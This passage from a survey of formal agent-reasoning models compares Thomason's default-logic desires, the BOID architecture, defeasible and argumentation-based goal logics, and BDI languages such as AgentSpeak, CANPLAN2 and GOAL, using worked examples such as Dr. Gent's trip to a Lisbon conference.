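2. Start from the known facts and repeatedly apply any rule whose condition is already among the conclusions and whose own conclusion doesn't contradict E.
3. If this produces exactly E, then E is an extension.

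Some sets of rules have several extensions. In an example from Thomason, a parent has asked his daughter to turn off the porch light, which gives him a reason to believe it is off. But it was on when he last saw it, which gives him a reason to believe it is on. The light is off in one extension and on in the other. Thomason calls the two conflicting beliefs prima facie (holding at first glance) and the belief the parent settles on all-things-considered. The default rules represent the prima facie beliefs, and the extension he chooses represents the all-things-considered ones. He settles on "off" because his daughter is reliable, which is information the two rules do not contain.

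### Desires as defaults

Desires behave similarly, since an agent may have to drop one to act on another. Thomason therefore writes desires as default rules too, marked to distinguish them from beliefs. For example, an agent believes that coffee is available, that decaf is available wherever coffee is, and that it has to order decaf to have it. The agent would like some decaf if it is available. These rules have a single extension, in which the agent orders decaf and has it.

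Mixing belief rules and desire rules makes wishful thinking possible. If beliefs and desires had equal standing, the rules for Thomason's hiker, who expects to get wet but would rather stay dry, would have a second extension in which it rains and she stays dry. Thomason rules this out by giving beliefs precedence, so a desire rule can't apply if belief rules whose conditions already hold lead to the opposite conclusion. This also matters for planning. If wishes could override beliefs, someone who has left his umbrella at home and wants it with him in an hour could plan to stand still and expect to have it by then.

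Thomason then extends the story. Once the hiker is wet, she would like to change into dry clothes. To change she would have to go home, which means two extra hours of walking that she would rather avoid. Thomason wants two extensions, one in which she changes and walks, and one in which she stays wet and avoids the walk. But the set he lists for the second option also includes the change of clothes. His rules make this unavoidable, because none of them can lead to the conclusion that she doesn't change. "If she changes, she goes home" is a default, so she can't reason backwards from not walking to not changing. She could reason this way if the two beliefs about the walk were ordinary conditionals, written with ⊃, and the rules would then have the two extensions Thomason describes.

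The logic generates the hiker's options but doesn't determine which one she should choose. Thomason uses numerical utilities for that choice, but only when the conflict is between desires. Suppose a robot wants to clear block *c*, and has one reason to believe that block *a* is on top of it and another to believe that block *b* is. Choosing the extension with the more attractive plan would be a mistake, since that plan may rest on the false belief. If a failed attempt does no harm, the robot can try either plan and fall back on the other.

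### Wishful thinking without a conflict

Giving beliefs precedence doesn't prevent all wishful thinking. Suppose an agent would like decaf and believes that it can have decaf only if decaf is available, but doesn't know whether any is. No belief conflicts with the desire, so the desire rule applies and adds "the agent has decaf" to the extension. The belief rule then adds "decaf is available", so the agent concludes that there is decaf because it wants some.

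This happens because an extension is a single set of formulas, with no record of which came from beliefs and which from desires. "The agent has decaf" was added to the set as a desire, but the belief rule is applied to it as if it were a fact. The possibilistic model avoids this mistake because it computes beliefs without using desires.

To fix this, Thomason adds planning. He treats each extension as what the agent would like, within the limits of what it believes, and combines it with a possible plan. He keeps the combination only if everything in it follows from the agent's beliefs and the steps of the plan, without using the desire rules. Ordering decaf therefore can't count as a successful plan until the agent has some reason to believe there is decaf to order. In this system, desires only narrow down the plans an agent may adopt, so an agent without desires may adopt any feasible plan.

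### The BOID architecture

BOID adds rules for obligations and earlier intentions to those for beliefs and desires. Broersen and colleagues designed it for an agent with too much input, whose main problem is deciding which desires and obligations to follow, more than finding ways to fulfil them. The four kinds of rule can conflict in fifteen ways: four within one kind, six between two kinds, four among three kinds, and one among all four.

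Every rule has a number, and rules with lower numbers take priority. In the simplest version, no two rules have the same number, and the agent does the following:

1. Start with its observations, which no rule can override.
2. Find the applicable rules, meaning those whose condition is in the current set and whose conclusion the set doesn't contradict.
3. Apply the one with the lowest number among those that would add something new, and add its conclusion and whatever follows logically.
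4. Repeat from step 2 until no rule adds anything.

If belief rules have the lowest numbers, the agent works out everything its beliefs imply before it considers a desire. After following a desire or an obligation, it returns to its beliefs to see what else would then be true.

A variant of Broersen and colleagues' hotel example illustrates the procedure. Dr. Gent intends to go to a conference. He is obliged to take a cheap room and would like one near the conference, but he believes that no cheap room is nearby.

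| Kind | Rule |
|---|---|
| Intention | he goes to the conference |
| Belief | if he goes and takes a cheap room, it is far away |
| Belief | if he goes and takes a room nearby, it is expensive |
| Obligation | if he goes, he takes a cheap room |
| Desire | if he goes, he has a room nearby |

No belief rule applies at first, so he starts with the intention to go. If obligations come before desires, he adds the cheap room and then infers from his beliefs that it is far away, which blocks the desire for a room nearby. If desires come first, he adds the room nearby, concludes that it is expensive, and can no longer meet the obligation. If the obligation and the desire have equal priority, the procedure follows both paths and produces both extensions.

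The agent completes each extension before choosing between them because a choice can have consequences that the original conflict doesn't include. Broersen and colleagues borrow an example in which Al is obliged to do one task for Bob and another for Chris, but can't do both. If he decides against Bob's task, he also ought to tell Bob. The task may be trivial while failing to tell Bob would ruin Al's reputation. An agent that compared only the two tasks would overlook this, because the duty to tell Bob arises only once Al has decided not to help him.

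### Agent types

The order of the four kinds of rule determines what Broersen and colleagues call the agent's type. Of the 24 possible orders, six put beliefs first, and agents with these orders are *realistic*. The letters below give the order, with I for intentions.

| Order | Earlier intentions | Obligations and desires |
|---|---|---|
| BIOD | override both (stable) | social |
| BIDO | override both (stable) | selfish |
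| BOID | override desires only | social |
| BDIO | override obligations only | selfish |
| BODI | override neither (open-minded) | social |
| BDOI | override neither (open-minded) | selfish |

Obligations override desires in a social agent, and the reverse holds in a selfish one. A stable agent that intends to go to the cinema still goes when it learns that it ought to visit its mother, unless something makes it reconsider.

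These types are crude because every rule of one kind outranks every rule of another. A selfish agent puts a desire to keep its shoes dry ahead of an obligation to pull a child out of a pond, and a social agent puts even the most minor regulation ahead of its strongest desire. The possibilistic model, by contrast, can distinguish weak desires from strong ones, and later versions of BOID let the designer rank some obligations above others.

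### The Prolog prototype

Broersen and colleagues wrote a prototype in the programming language Prolog to check whether the agent types behave as expected. In one test, an agent wants a holiday but believes that it can't get time off, and that without time off there will be no holiday. A realistic agent concludes that it will have neither. An agent that puts desires first concludes that it will have the holiday without the time off. The realistic agent's output does not include the wish for a holiday, whereas a possibilistic agent would still desire the holiday but not choose it as a goal.

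In another test, an agent intends to go to a conference and wants a good hotel, and its secretary has already booked an expensive flight. The agent is obliged not to spend too much, and believes that with an expensive flight it must take a cheap hotel to meet this obligation. The social agent takes the cheap hotel. According to the published result, the selfish agent goes to the conference on the expensive flight, stays in the good hotel and ignores the obligation.

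But the selfish agent should still apply the obligation under the definition of an applicable rule, since its set does not include the statement that it *has* spent too much. It would then have an expensive flight and a good hotel, and conclude that it has not overspent. As with the hiker, the belief rule works in only one direction. The designer has to add another rule stating that an expensive flight and a good hotel together cost too much. Dr. Gent's example above needs two belief rules for the same reason.

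When several extensions remain, a further component selects one and passes it to a planner. Broersen and colleagues suggest selecting at random, preferring extensions with more desires, or preferring those that overlap most with the others, and say that all their suggestions have drawbacks. If the planner can't find a feasible plan, it receives the next-best extension. Choosing goals before plans can still lead to worse choices, because the agent keeps an extension even if the plan for it is bad. For example, an agent might select an expensive hotel over a slightly less attractive one and discover only afterwards that getting there takes three buses. Since a plan exists, the agent never reconsiders the other hotel. Broersen and colleagues left the connection between selecting an extension and planning for further research.

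### Reasoning backwards from a purpose

The original BOID can make an agent save a drowning child instead of keeping a lunch appointment, but only because the designer gives the obligation to save the child a higher priority. The rules contain no reason for that priority. In *BOID∗*, Pandžić, Broersen and Aarts (2022) try to supply a reason using abduction, which means applying a rule backwards. For example, someone who knows that birds fly and sees an animal flying may guess that it is a bird. Abduction is a risky way to discover facts, but a natural way to work out what a purpose requires.

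In BOID∗, desires and obligations take the form "in order to achieve *a*, do *b*". An agent that wants dinner reasons that it has to buy pasta, and that to do so it has to go to the supermarket. It then forms intentions to go there, to buy pasta once it has gone, and to have dinner once it has bought the pasta.

The agent by the pond has two such chains. It ought to help the child in order to save a life, and it ought to meet its friend in order to keep a promise. It ranks saving lives above keeping promises, so it helps the child, and its earlier intention to have lunch loses all priority. The designer still supplies the ranking, but it now covers values instead of individual actions. A single ranking can settle many cases if the designer has also written the rules that connect each action to a value.

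BOID∗ also solves the decaf problem. The agent wants decaf and reasons backwards to the condition that some must be available. Since the agent has derived this condition only as a requirement, it doesn't come to believe that there is decaf. It forms a conditional intention to have decaf if there is any, which has no effect until it finds out. Pandžić and colleagues work through these examples by hand and leave implementation to future work.

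### Ranked alternatives in defeasible logic

BOID needs separate rules for desires and intentions. Governatori, Olivieri and colleagues (2015), in *The Rationale behind the Concept of Goal*, derive desires, goals and intentions from a single kind of rule, whose conclusion is a list of alternatives in order of preference. They use defeasible logic, in which a rule holds unless a competing rule defeats it. In their example, Alice has this rule for Saturdays:

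saturday ⇒ visit John ⊙ visit her parents ⊙ watch a film

The symbol ⊙ means roughly "or failing that". Suppose John is away this weekend and a quarantine order forbids Alice from visiting her parents' building.

| Attitude | Which alternatives count | Alice's result |
|---|---|---|
| Desire | every one whose opposite no stronger rule supports | all three |
| Goal | the most preferred one | visit John |
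| Intention | the first that her beliefs don't rule out | visit her parents |
| Social intention | the first that neither her beliefs nor the norms rule out | watch a film |

In this system, a goal can be something the agent knows is impossible, so an intention is closer to what other sections call a goal. The list also represents a fallback plan. Alice doesn't have to reconsider what she wants when she learns that John is away, because she has already ranked the alternatives.

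A designer can also declare one rule superior to another. Suppose that under a second rule, if John is ill, Alice prefers not to visit him, or failing that, to keep the visit short. If the Saturday rule is superior, Alice's goals are to visit John and to keep the visit short. If neither rule is superior, she desires both to visit him and not to visit him, and she gets no goal from either rule.

The logic labels each conclusion as a belief, a desire or something else, so a desire for decaf can't produce a belief that there is any. The designer may, however, let belief rules extend a desire to its consequences. If Alice usually takes John chocolates when she visits him, her desire to visit leads to a desire to take him some. When belief rules extend intentions in the same way, a patient who intends to have treatment and knows it will hurt also intends to suffer some pain. Governatori and colleagues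 accept this conclusion, although avoiding it was a main aim of earlier logics of intention. The designer can prevent it by not letting belief rules extend intentions, but Alice then needs a separate rule for intending to take chocolates.

Their main result is a proof that an algorithm can find every belief, obligation, desire, goal and intention in time proportional to the size of the theory, which they measure by counting the rules and every occurrence of a basic proposition or its negation. Each time the algorithm establishes a conclusion, it shrinks the problem by removing that conclusion from the conditions of the remaining rules, discarding rules that can no longer apply, and shortening the lists of alternatives.

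This speed depends on a simple language. Rules can mention only basic propositions and their negations, perhaps labelled as desires or obligations, so Alice can't have the belief "John is at home or at work". The possibilistic model allows such formulas, but each of its entailment checks can be slow. Governatori and colleagues think the main drawback of their own approach is that ordinary descriptions are difficult to translate into rules.

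### Arguing about desires

Default and defeasible rules determine which conclusions an agent may draw. Argumentation systems also represent its reasons, as arguments that can attack one another. In Phan Minh Dung's standard framework, an agent may accept a set of arguments if no member attacks another and, whenever an outside argument attacks a member, some member attacks that argument. An extension is a set of arguments instead of a set of formulas. A *preferred* extension is an acceptable set that no larger acceptable set contains.

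Rahwan and Amgoud's *An Argumentation-Based Approach for Practical Reasoning* uses three argumentation frameworks, one each for beliefs, desires and plans. Arguments for beliefs have levels of certainty, and the system compares arguments about what to pursue by the worth of the desires and the cost of the resources. An agent can therefore give up a desire because a belief behind it is doubtful, or a plan because it costs too much.

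*A Constrained Argumentation System for Practical Reasoning* defines the three kinds of argument in full. With Dr. Gent as the agent, they might look like this:

| Kind of argument | What it supports | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Epistemic | a belief | Flaky has a clash of dates, and if so he is unavailable, so he is unavailable |
| Explanatory | that the agent has reason for a desire | the paper is accepted and Flaky is unavailable, so Dr. Gent desires to present |
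| Instrumental | that the agent can fulfil a desire | he has the money and a free week, so he can fly to Lisbon and present |

An epistemic argument attacks any argument that relies on a belief it contradicts. For example, if Dr. Gent's secretary has seen Flaky's plane ticket, there is an argument that Flaky is available after all. This argument attacks the explanatory argument for presenting the paper. Two explanatory arguments attack each other if they rely on contradictory desires. Two instrumental arguments attack each other if their plans have incompatible starting conditions or effects, or if one plan would destroy the conditions that the other needs.

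The system doesn't rank the two accounts of Flaky, so it has one extension in which he is available and another in which he isn't. In general, its stable extensions for beliefs (those that attack every argument they leave out) correspond exactly to the largest consistent subsets of the belief base. The agent could therefore learn just as much by finding those subsets directly, without using attacks between epistemic arguments. To believe the secretary over Flaky, Dr. Gent needs something like Rahwan and Amgoud's levels of certainty.

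The "constraint" in the title is that an extension containing an instrumental argument for a desire must also contain an explanatory one, so that an agent never pursues something just because it can. The system also considers all three kinds of argument together. According to the paper, a system that chooses desires before considering plans may accept a desire the agent has no way to fulfill and reject one it could have fulfilled.

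Later work has added norms to the same framework. In *Argumentation-based Reasoning about Plans, Maintenance Goals and Norms*, Shams, De Vos and colleagues start from a planning problem and use arguments to decide what the agent should do when goals conflict with one another or with norms. Because plans are available from the start, the agent can consider the later consequences of satisfying a goal or breaking a norm before it decides.

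### The beliefs behind a goal

The argument systems distinguish a reason for having a desire from a reason for thinking it achievable. Work closer to psychology distinguishes more kinds of supporting belief. In *Reasons*, Castelfranchi (1996) argued that an agent's goals depend on a structure of supporting beliefs, and that changes in those beliefs explain how it revises its goals. Castelfranchi and Paglieri (2007) developed this into an account of how a desire becomes an intention in *The role of beliefs in goal dynamics*.

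A proposal in the *Proceedings of the Second Summer School on Argumentation* (2016) lists the four stages of their model. A goal becomes active, then pursuable, then chosen, and finally executable, at which point it is an intention. For the traveller, the process might go like this:

| Stage | State of the goal | A belief that could matter |
|---|---|---|
| Activation | active (a desire) | there is an exhibition in Athens that she would enjoy |
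| Evaluation | pursuable | the exhibition is still open in June |
| Deliberation | chosen | she can't afford both Athens and Oslo |
| Checking | executable (an intention) | her passport is valid |

(Deliberation here means choosing between goals, not computing desires from rules.)

The possibilistic model would leave the traveller's belief about her passport to the planner, unless the belief base connected passports with travel. Having four stages makes it easier to say how far back a goal must move when a belief changes. If her passport has expired, Athens can remain her choice while she renews it, but if the exhibition has closed, she may have no reason to go. Castelfranchi and Paglieri's analysis isn't formal, though they intended it to influence formal models. The 2016 proposal aims to formalise it with arguments.

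### The office-or-beach test

An agent may equally desire a day at the office and a day at the beach but be unable to have both. Depending on the version, possibilistic goal election then gives the agent either "office or beach" or both places as goals.

In BOID, the agent has two desire rules without conditions, and "not both" is among its observations. If the rules have different numbers, the one with the lower number takes priority. The designer has then made the choice, perhaps unintentionally, since the second version of the Prolog prototype tries rules of the same kind in the order they appear in the program. If the numbers are equal, the agent gets one extension with the office and one with the beach. Each contains one of the desires, so preferring extensions with more desires doesn't help, and the agent may as well choose at random.

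Other attitudes can break the tie. A social agent goes to the office if it has an obligation to be there. A selfish agent considers its desires first, so it still has both extensions. A stable agent follows an earlier intention if it has one. Once it has chosen the beach, that choice becomes an earlier intention for the next round, so it doesn't choose at random again.

The constrained argumentation system has an explanatory argument for each desire. These arguments don't attack each other, because being at the beach is not the logical negation of being at the office. The conflict has to arise between the plans. If the effects of the office plan include "not at the beach", and those of the beach plan include "not at the office", the two plans attack each other and the system has two extensions. Both extensions contain the explanatory arguments for both desires, but each contains only one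 plan. This describes the situation well, since an agent that goes to the office hasn't stopped wanting to be at the beach.

The result changes if the designer lists only "at the office" and "at the beach" as effects and puts "not both" in the belief base. The test for conflict between plans compares only their conditions and effects, without using the agent's beliefs, so it finds no contradiction. Neither plan attacks the other, and the agent intends to do both. The system also handles only conflicts between pairs of plans, so the traveller with two weeks of leave would intend to take all three of her week-long trips.

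| System | Result for two equal desires | What the designer has to supply |
|---|---|---|
| BOID, all priorities different | whichever rule comes first | a complete order of the rules |
| BOID, equal priorities | two extensions, one for each place | an order of the kinds of rule, and a way to select an extension |
| Defeasible logic | both desired, but no goal or intention | lists of alternatives, and a superior rule for each conflict |
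| Constrained argumentation | two extensions, one for each plan | plans with all their relevant effects |

(The result for defeasible logic assumes that the designer writes "beach" as "not office", so that the two rules contradict each other directly.)

None of these systems needs a number for how strongly the agent believes or desires anything, so the designer doesn't need the common scale that the possibilistic model requires. But the designer has to anticipate conflicts. To add a desire to a possibilistic agent, the designer chooses its conditions and perhaps a degree, and the agent can then compare it with every other desire. In defeasible logic, the designer has to check a new rule against each rule that might oppose it and decide which is superior, or the agent may end up with no goal.

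## Comparison with belief-desire-intention agents

Belief-desire-intention (BDI) agents record their choices as intentions, whereas an agent in the possibilistic model works out its goals from its current beliefs and rules and keeps no record of what it chose before. An agent that equally wants a day at the office and a day at the beach has to choose one and stick to it. Without a record of its choice, it could choose again every ten minutes and spend the whole day driving between the two.

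Bratman argues that real agents need intentions because they don't have time to compare all their options afresh at every moment. An ideal reasoner could do this and would have little use for intentions. In the design that Bratman, Israel and Pollack proposed in 1988, a filter checks each new option against the agent's existing plans and discards incompatible ones without weighing their merits. A separate override mechanism picks out options that deserve consideration despite the conflict. The filter lets the traveller bound for Athens quickly turn down a June wedding. If the bride is her sister, the override lets the invitation through and she reconsiders the trip.

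If the override lets too little through, a person misses her sister's wedding because she never reconsiders her plans, and if it lets too much through, she reconsiders them all the time and usually leaves them unchanged. The best setting depends on how fast the world changes. David Kinny and Michael Georgeff tested this in 1991 in a simulated world where chances to score points appeared and vanished. Bold agents, which finished a plan before reconsidering, did better when the world changed slowly, while cautious agents, which reconsidered constantly, did better when it changed fast.

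### The BDI loop

A BDI agent repeats the same loop for as long as it runs. Agiollo and Omicini (2025), in *Integrating Machine Learning into Belief-Desire-Intention Agents*, describe its main steps, to which many systems add a check on old intentions (step 6):

1. Belief revision: the agent combines new information with what it already believes.
2. Option generation: it produces a set of desires from its beliefs and its current intentions.
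3. Filtering: it discards desires that its beliefs make unachievable and commits to a consistent set of the rest. These are its intentions.
4. Planning: it finds a plan for each intention, usually in a library that programmers wrote beforehand.
5. Action: it carries out the next step of a plan.
6. Reconsideration: it drops intentions that it has achieved or can no longer achieve, and returns to step 1.

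Suppose Dr. Gent follows this loop when Flaky says he can't go to Lisbon. Option generation might give Dr. Gent three desires: to present the paper himself, to send a student, or to ask the organisers for a video talk. He commits to the first and starts looking for flights. The next day a friend invites him to go sailing during the week of the conference. He would enjoy that, but his intention to be in Lisbon rules it out before he considers its merits.

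### Where BDI agents get their desires

Rao and Georgeff's logic takes an agent's goals as given, since whoever describes the agent chooses its goal worlds. Intentions are also given, as a set of intention worlds that are cut-down versions of the goal worlds.

The logic also distinguishes agents by how firmly they hold on to their goals. Sardina and Padgham, in *Goals in the Context of BDI Plan Failure and Planning*, summarise three strategies:

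| Commitment | The agent drops a goal if it believes that |
|---|---|
| blind | it has achieved the goal |
| single-minded | it has achieved the goal, or the goal is impossible |
| open-minded | it has achieved the goal, the goal is impossible, or its reason for the goal no longer holds |

Programmers can't run this logic directly, so they use languages such as AgentSpeak. An AgentSpeak program consists mainly of plan rules, each with a triggering event, a context the agent must believe, and a list of steps. One of Dr. Gent's rules might have the event "Flaky cancels", the context "the paper is accepted", and the steps "buy a ticket, book a room, give the talk". When the event occurs, the agent collects all the rules for it, picks one whose context it believes, and adds that rule's steps to its intentions. A step can itself be an event that triggers further rules. "Buy a ticket", for example,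 might have one rule for booking online and another for ringing a travel agent.

In such a program, a goal is a task that an event triggers. The agent has no separate description of what it wants to be true. Whoever writes the rule for "Flaky cancels" decides both that Dr. Gent should want to present the paper and how he should go about it, whereas a desire-generation rule covers only what he should want.

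Sardina and Padgham point out that AgentSpeak agents commit very weakly to their intentions, because an agent may drop a whole intention as soon as it can't take the next step. In their example, a thirsty agent goes to a shop for a can of soda and finds it sold out. A sensible agent would buy a bottle of water instead, but an AgentSpeak agent may give up on quenching its thirst altogether. An agent in CANPLAN, a language with stronger commitment, may wait in the shop until someone delivers more soda.

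In Sardina and Padgham's own language, CANPLAN2, an agent sensibly abandons a blocked plan only if it can start another, and otherwise it waits. Each goal can also have a success condition and a failure condition, and the agent stops pursuing the goal as soon as it believes either condition holds. Sardina and Padgham define the language by listing exactly which steps an agent can take in which circumstances, and they prove results about the commitment that follows from this definition.

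CANPLAN2 also has a "motivation library" of rules that turn beliefs into goals. For example, a cleaning robot that is not busy and believes the room is dirty may adopt the goal of a clean room and pursue it until the room is clean or other work comes in. Such a rule resembles a desire-generation rule whose only condition is a belief, but it has no degrees, and it creates a goal to pursue rather than a desire that must still compete with others.

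The language GOAL goes further in separating what an agent wants from what it does. *Agent Programming with Declarative Goals*, by de Boer, Hindriks and colleagues, defines a GOAL agent's mental state as a set of beliefs paired with a set of goals. The beliefs must be consistent. Each goal must be logically possible and something the agent doesn't yet believe to be true. Goals may conflict, so an agent can have the goal of being at home and the goal of being at the cinema without having the goal of being in both places at once.

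In GOAL, any statement that a goal entails is also a goal, unless the agent already believes it. If a GOAL version of Dr. Gent has the goal of having a ticket and a room, he therefore also has the goal of having a ticket. Once he has bought one, the ticket is no longer a goal, but the room still is. This is better than the possibilistic model, in which he desires the pair without desiring the ticket, and elects the goal of paying the conference fee again after he has paid it. The drawback is that he also has the goal of either having a ticket or losing his passport. That does no harm while he still has the original goal, since losing his passport wouldn't achieve it.

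A GOAL agent adds new goals with a special action, "adopt", and can remove them with another, "drop". The programmer decides when the agent performs these actions. De Boer and colleagues provide a logic for proving that a GOAL program does what it should, and use it to prove an example program correct.

| System | Where goals come from |
|---|---|
| Rao and Georgeff's logic | whoever describes the agent specifies them |
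| AgentSpeak | events trigger them, through plan rules |
| CANPLAN2 | events trigger them, or rules derive them from beliefs |
| GOAL | a starting list, plus the goals the agent adopts while running |
| possibilistic model | rules derive desires from beliefs and other desires, and the agent elects goals from these |

### Where the rule model fits in the loop

da Costa Pereira and Tettamanzi call theirs a possibilistic BDI model. It covers the loop's first three steps, with deliberation as option generation and goal election as the filter. They leave planning out of scope, and their agent has no intentions in Bratman's sense.

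In the standard loop, option generation takes the agent's current intentions into account, whereas in the possibilistic model, deliberation uses only the agent's beliefs and rules, and election uses only its beliefs and desires. Two agents with the same beliefs and rules therefore always elect the same goals, even if one is halfway through a plan. An earlier choice can affect which goals the agent elects only if the agent has a belief about that choice and a rule mentions that belief.

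An elected goal is also less specific than an intention. In an example that Dubois and colleagues adapt, a woman has a taste for sushi, which is a desire, and intends to eat it at a particular restaurant today. The possibilistic language cannot explicitly represent time, so election can give her the goal of eating sushi but not of eating it today.

The unified account of goals by van Riemsdijk and colleagues shows how much depends on time. They define a goal as a mental attitude representing "preferred progressions" of the agent and its surroundings, meaning ways in which events could unfold, that the agent has chosen to put effort into bringing about. Most kinds of goal in the literature fit this definition, and a logic of time can express them:

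| Kind of goal | What the agent wants | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| achievement | φ to be true at some point | ◇φ |
| maintenance | φ to be true always | □φ |
| query | to find out whether φ is true | ◇(Bφ ∨ B¬φ) |
| perform | to have done action *a* | ◇done(*a*) |

Here ◇ means "at some point", □ means "always", and Bφ means that the agent believes φ. Some cases are mixed, such as keeping something true until a deadline, or waiting for something to go wrong and then fixing it.

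The possibilistic language has neither ◇ nor □, so it can't distinguish between achieving something and maintaining it. This seems to be why Dr. Gent keeps electing to pay his fee even after he has paid it. It would be right to keep electing a maintenance goal, such as staying healthy, when it is already true, but a fee only needs to be paid once.

Van Riemsdijk and colleagues also describe the life cycle of a goal. A newly adopted goal is usually *suspended* until the agent pursues it, when it becomes *active* and the agent makes plans for it. The agent may suspend it again if something more important comes up, and eventually drops it. This would suit Dr. Gent, whose trip to Lisbon is less urgent than the fee. He could adopt both goals and suspend the trip while he pays the fee, whereas possibilistic election either includes the trip among his goals now or leaves it out.

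### Flaky changes his mind again

A few weeks after the rumour about the hotels, Flaky returns to Dr. Gent's office and says that he can go to Lisbon after all. He is holding his ticket, so this time Dr. Gent trusts him to degree 0.9.

The belief change operator makes the best worlds with Flaky available fully possible again, so Dr. Gent's belief that Flaky is unavailable falls to 0. He now believes to degree 0.9 that Flaky is available.

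He then deliberates again, starting from no desires. The rule for presenting requires the belief that the paper is accepted and Flaky is unavailable, which now has degree min(1, 0) = 0, so the rule has no effect. The rule for the ticket and room requires a desire to present, so it has no effect either. Only the rule for paying the fee still applies.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that Flaky is unavailable | 0.75 | 0 |
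| Belief that Flaky is available | 0 | 0.9 |
| Desire to pay the registration | 1 | 1 |
| Desire to present the paper | 0.75 | 0 |
| Desire for a ticket and a room | 0.75 | 0 |
| Elected goal | pay | pay |

The rule model does best at dropping desires that have lost their reasons. If Flaky recovers, the only reason for wanting the trip is gone, so that desire disappears, along with the further desires that depended on it. Nobody has to write a separate instruction to stop wanting the trip.

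But even a weak source, perhaps just a rumour, can overturn a belief and so remove a desire that depends on it. Dr. Gent's desire to present would also have fallen to 0 if he had trusted Flaky only to degree 0.2.

If Flaky then drops out again and Dr. Gent trusts him to degree 0.75, Dr. Gent's desire to present returns to 0.75. It can keep switching between 0.75 and 0 for as long as Flaky keeps changing his mind. These changes also weaken unrelated beliefs. Dr. Gent's belief that full planes mean no ticket, already down to 0.6 after Flaky's recovery, disappears when Flaky drops out again.

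### What if he has already bought the ticket?

The published election algorithms never make the trip a goal, so Dr. Gent wouldn't have bought a ticket. The repaired algorithm adds desires one at a time as long as they remain possible together. With it, he would have elected both paying and presenting, and his planner could have bought him a ticket to Lisbon before Flaky came back.

In the rule model, he is certain that he now has a ticket, but none of his rules has that belief as a condition, so he wants neither to use the ticket nor to get his money back. A designer could add a rule by which he desires a refund if he believes that he has a ticket and that Flaky is available. This desire would have degree 0.9.

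The designer could also try to imitate commitment with a rule that makes the agent want to present the paper if he has a ticket. But the agent is certain that he has a ticket, so his desire to present would have degree 1, up from 0.75 when he thought nobody else could give the talk.

In BOID, an earlier intention is another rule that the agent has to apply again each time it builds an extension. Its effect depends on how the designer writes it. If the intention is "if Flaky is unavailable, I present", it has no effect once Flaky is available. If it is "I present", it still applies, and what the agent does depends on its type. Suppose Dr. Gent is obliged to save the department's money by staying at home if Flaky can go. A stable agent puts intentions before obligations and flies to Lisbon anyway, while an open-minded social agent puts obligations first and stays at home.

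Under the BDI commitment strategies, a blindly committed Dr. Gent flies to Lisbon, and so does a single-minded one, because he can still present the paper. Both would arrive to find Flaky presenting it. An open-minded Dr. Gent cancels because his reason for going is gone.

CANPLAN2's rule for switching plans applies only when the current plan is blocked, and Flaky's recovery doesn't stop Dr. Gent from getting on a plane. So the programmer has to make "Flaky is available" the failure condition of the goal. Flaky's absence then appears twice in the program, once as the reason to adopt the goal and once, negated, as the reason to give it up. If the programmer leaves out the failure condition and the success condition is "the paper has been presented", Dr. Gent keeps pursuing the goal until he hears that Flaky has given the talk.

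An open-minded agent needs to know why it has each of its goals, and desire-generation rules provide this information. The two approaches could naturally be combined in an agent that forms intentions from its elected goals and reconsiders an intention when the desire behind it weakens. Setting a threshold for how far the desire must weaken wouldn't be enough to keep the agent steady, however, because Dr. Gent's desire falls straight to 0 rather than weakening gradually, and may return the following week. He would also need a way to account for the drawbacks of changing plans.

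### BDI agents and decision theory

Decision theory handles the cost of changing plans without using intentions. Suppose that having the paper presented is worth 1,000 euros to Dr. Gent, and that there is a 10 per cent chance that Flaky won't turn up despite his promise. This chance is a separate assumption, because the trust of 0.9 is not a probability. If Dr. Gent goes too, as a precaution, he gains 0.1 × 1,000 = 100 euros on average, before costs. A plane ticket costs 300 euros and the rest of the trip costs 80.

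| Situation | Cost of going from now on | Best choice |
|---|---|---|
| he has no ticket | 380 | stay |
| he has a ticket and can't return it | 80 | go |
| he has a ticket and can return it for 250 | 330 | stay and return it |

The ticket matters because it changes what the rest of the trip will cost him; the money he has already spent is irrelevant. None of the commitment strategies separates remaining costs from past spending, because none accounts for refunds. The rule model doesn't include costs either.

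However, Dr. Gent needs a probability, several prices and time to do the calculation, and he has to redo it whenever something changes. Intentions were supposed to reduce these demands. Commitment makes most sense as a shortcut for agents that lack the information or time to calculate, although it will sometimes lead one of them to make an unnecessary trip to Lisbon.

Dastani, Hulstijn and van der Torre compared BDI research with qualitative decision theory (QDT), the study of decisions without precise probabilities and utilities, in *BDI and QDT* (2001). They concluded that each could contribute to the other. BDI research had studied how intentions connect one decision with the next, while QDT had developed ways to calculate candidate goals from desires. By this division, da Costa Pereira and Tettamanzi's model belongs mostly to QDT, despite its name, because it calculates candidate goals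 in detail but doesn't connect one decision with the next.

The two traditions are closer in theory than in practice. A decision tree has points where the agent chooses, points where the outcome depends on chance, and a payoff at the end of each branch. Rao and Georgeff showed how to turn such a tree into the worlds of their logic. Each possible combination of chance outcomes becomes a separate world, and the payoffs help determine which courses of action the agent intends. But the programming languages that followed use neither probabilities nor payoffs.

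### Can goals influence beliefs?

In all these systems, beliefs shape goals. *The role of goals in belief selection* (Boella, da Costa Pereira and colleagues, 2010) lists three ways this happens. Beliefs turn conditional desires into unconditional ones, help determine which desires become goals, and help the agent choose plans. The paper then considers how goals might influence beliefs, which may seem like wishful thinking.

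Boella and colleagues avoid this by separating the task of finding acceptable sets of beliefs from the task of choosing one. When an agent revises its beliefs, several acceptable sets may fit the new information equally well. The agent doesn't use its goals to find these sets, but it may use them to choose between the sets. Boella and colleagues argue that in some cases an agent that does this performs better than one that doesn't.

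For example, Dr. Gent believes that a bus and a metro both run from Lisbon airport to the conference, then hears that only one is running today. He could give up either belief, and nothing he knows favours one over the other. Only the bus would get him there in time for his talk. If he selects the beliefs that include the bus running, he goes to the bus stop and may arrive on time. If he selects those that include the metro running, he takes the metro or stays at the airport, and is late either way. It would be wishful thinking, however, to keep believing the bus was running after reading a notice that it was cancelled.

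The possibilistic operator never offers the agent such a choice, because it always produces a single result. If Dr. Gent held both beliefs equally strongly, he would now believe that either the bus or the metro is running, but not know which. He could still elect the goal of arriving on time by bus, since a goal only has to be possible and he doesn't have to believe he will achieve it. In this case, at least, representing ignorance gives the same benefit as selecting beliefs by their usefulness, without the risk that he forgets why he believes the bus is running.

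### Looking ahead before committing

*Anticipatory Thinking in Normative Contexts* (Hübner, Yan and colleagues, 2026) extends the filtering step with an agent that simulates its own behaviour before committing to a goal, to check whether it would break any norms. The agent, built in Jason, a widely used version of AgentSpeak, copies itself and the system of norms, then runs the copy in a simulated environment. If the copy reaches the goal without breaking a norm, the agent commits. Otherwise it searches the other options that its existing plans allow and chooses the sequence that departs least from its usual preferences. If it finds none, it drops the goal.

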